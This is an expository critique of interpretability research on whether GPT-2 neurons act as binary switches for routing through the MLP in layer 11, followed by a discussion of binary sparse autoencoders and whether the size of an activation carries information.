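The eighth neuron, the exception handler, is 93 to 98% "mutually exclusive" with each of the other seven. This is the share of tokens on which only one of the two neurons fires, out of all tokens on which at least one does. The figure is high for almost any pair of a frequent and a rare neuron. For example, one of the seven fires on 78.3% of tokens and the exception handler on 11.3%. Their exclusivity is 95.7%, but it would be 89% if they were independent, and 86% even if the exception handler fired only when the other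 neuron did. On tokens where the exception handler fires, the first neuron still fires 32% of the time, and the remaining six each fire between 15% and 40% of the time. The association is clearly negative, but it is not the "hard IF/ELSE" that Balogh describes.

Balogh's control supports this. Of 1,000 random sets of seven frequent neurons and one rare one, 220 had a higher average exclusivity than the real set. But in the real set, the exception handler's firing rate falls by about 94 percentage points as more of the seven fire, while the largest fall in any random set was 53.5 points. This comparison somewhat favours the real set, because Balogh chose its neurons for their strong association with the MLP's nonlinearity.

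The intermediate values are more informative than the two ends.

| How many of the seven fire | Exception handler fires | Rise in perplexity without the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7% | 43.3% |
| 1 | 83.6% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 56.5% | 31.6% |
| 3 | 24.4% | 26.7% |
| 4 | 10.3% | 19.1% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 17.6% |
| 6 | 1.4% | 14.7% |
| 7 | 0.5% | 10.1% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Balogh removed the MLP's output and recorded how much perplexity rose, which shows how much the model depends on the MLP for each kind of token. The dependence declines gradually rather than dropping suddenly from one steady level to another.

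Each additional neuron that fires lowers the odds of the exception handler firing by a factor of between 2.4 and 4.0. We would expect such similar factors if each neuron contributed roughly equal evidence. The exception handler's firing rate looks more like a threshold, mainly because it is a percentage. Balogh compares the seven neurons to a quorum, a minimum number of votes, but with a quorum most of the change would occur at one count. Averaging over tokens could still hide sharper thresholds in particular contexts.

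Balogh also argues that whether the neurons fire is enough to predict the routing. A classifier identifying the quarter of tokens on which the MLP is most nonlinear was right 79.2% of the time given only which of eight neurons fired, and 78.8% given the exact activations. But always answering "no" would be right about 75% of the time, so neither version did much better than that. The labels also come from a threshold on a continuous quantity. For predicting the size of the MLP's output, exact activations explained 36% of the variance and on-off values only 22%.

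The interventions give no direct evidence of a switch. Silencing the exception handler alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, and forcing it to fire had no measurable effect. Balogh accepts this and calls the neuron "diagnostic, not causal". Removing the whole MLP shows where the layer matters, but not that the seven neurons control it. A direct test would silence or activate the seven neurons in steps and check whether the rest of the MLP's output changes abruptly.

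One of the objections Balogh answers is that neurons in this network look binary anyway, because their activation function, GELU, outputs values near zero for most negative inputs. Balogh replies convincingly that GELU can't explain which neurons fire together. The exception handler and the neuron in the earlier example fire together on 18,259 of 500,000 tokens, compared with about 44,200 if they were independent. An untrained network also lacks the gradient, although Balogh checked only its neurons with the same index numbers.

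The pattern did not appear in GPT-2 Medium and was much weaker in GPT-2 Large, but Balogh again tested neurons with the same index numbers, which have no shared meaning across separately trained models. These results are therefore weak evidence against the pattern in larger models, and a proper test would need a new search in each model. Balogh also suggests that small networks may need sharp switching because they have too few neurons for smoother solutions.

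The evidence still supports the claim that training produced a group of neurons whose joint firing tracks how much the MLP in layer 11 matters. It doesn't support the claim that the network makes a binary decision, or that any particular neuron carries one out. Balogh's view that the routing is binary while the signal is continuous is more cautious than calling the mechanism a switch, but the gradual declines in the table are evidence against binary routing too.

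### Does the size of an activation matter?

If features act as switches, replacing each activation with either 0 or one fixed nonzero value per feature should lose little information. Suppose a feature's nonzero activations are spread evenly from 0 to 10. The best single replacement for them is their average, 5, which leaves a mean squared error equal to 25% of their mean square. If the activations instead cluster around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the error is about 1%.

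Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, trained sparse autoencoders whose features can only be 0 or 1, and transcoders with the same restriction, which predict an MLP's output from its input. These binary versions reconstructed activations less accurately than ordinary ones, and substituting them for part of the language model worsened its predictions more. The exact sizes of feature activations therefore seem to carry information that the model uses.

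Some of the missing information may have moved to other features. In a model with 135 million parameters, one binary feature was active on more than half the tokens, while no ordinary feature was active on more than 10%. Very frequent binary features were hard to interpret, and Quirke and colleagues suspect that they store information that activation sizes would normally convey. When the researchers weighted features by how often the features fired, the binary ones were often harder to interpret than ordinary ones. In a single run with a larger model, however, the binary features were easier to interpret even with this weighting.

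The higher error doesn't by itself show how much information the activation sizes carry, because binary features are also harder to train. A more direct test would be to replace each feature's nonzero activations in a trained ordinary autoencoder with their average and measure how much worse the model's predictions become. Doing this for one feature at a time could also show which features are nearly binary. Quirke and colleagues expect both binary and continuous features to exist and suggest autoencoders that combine them.
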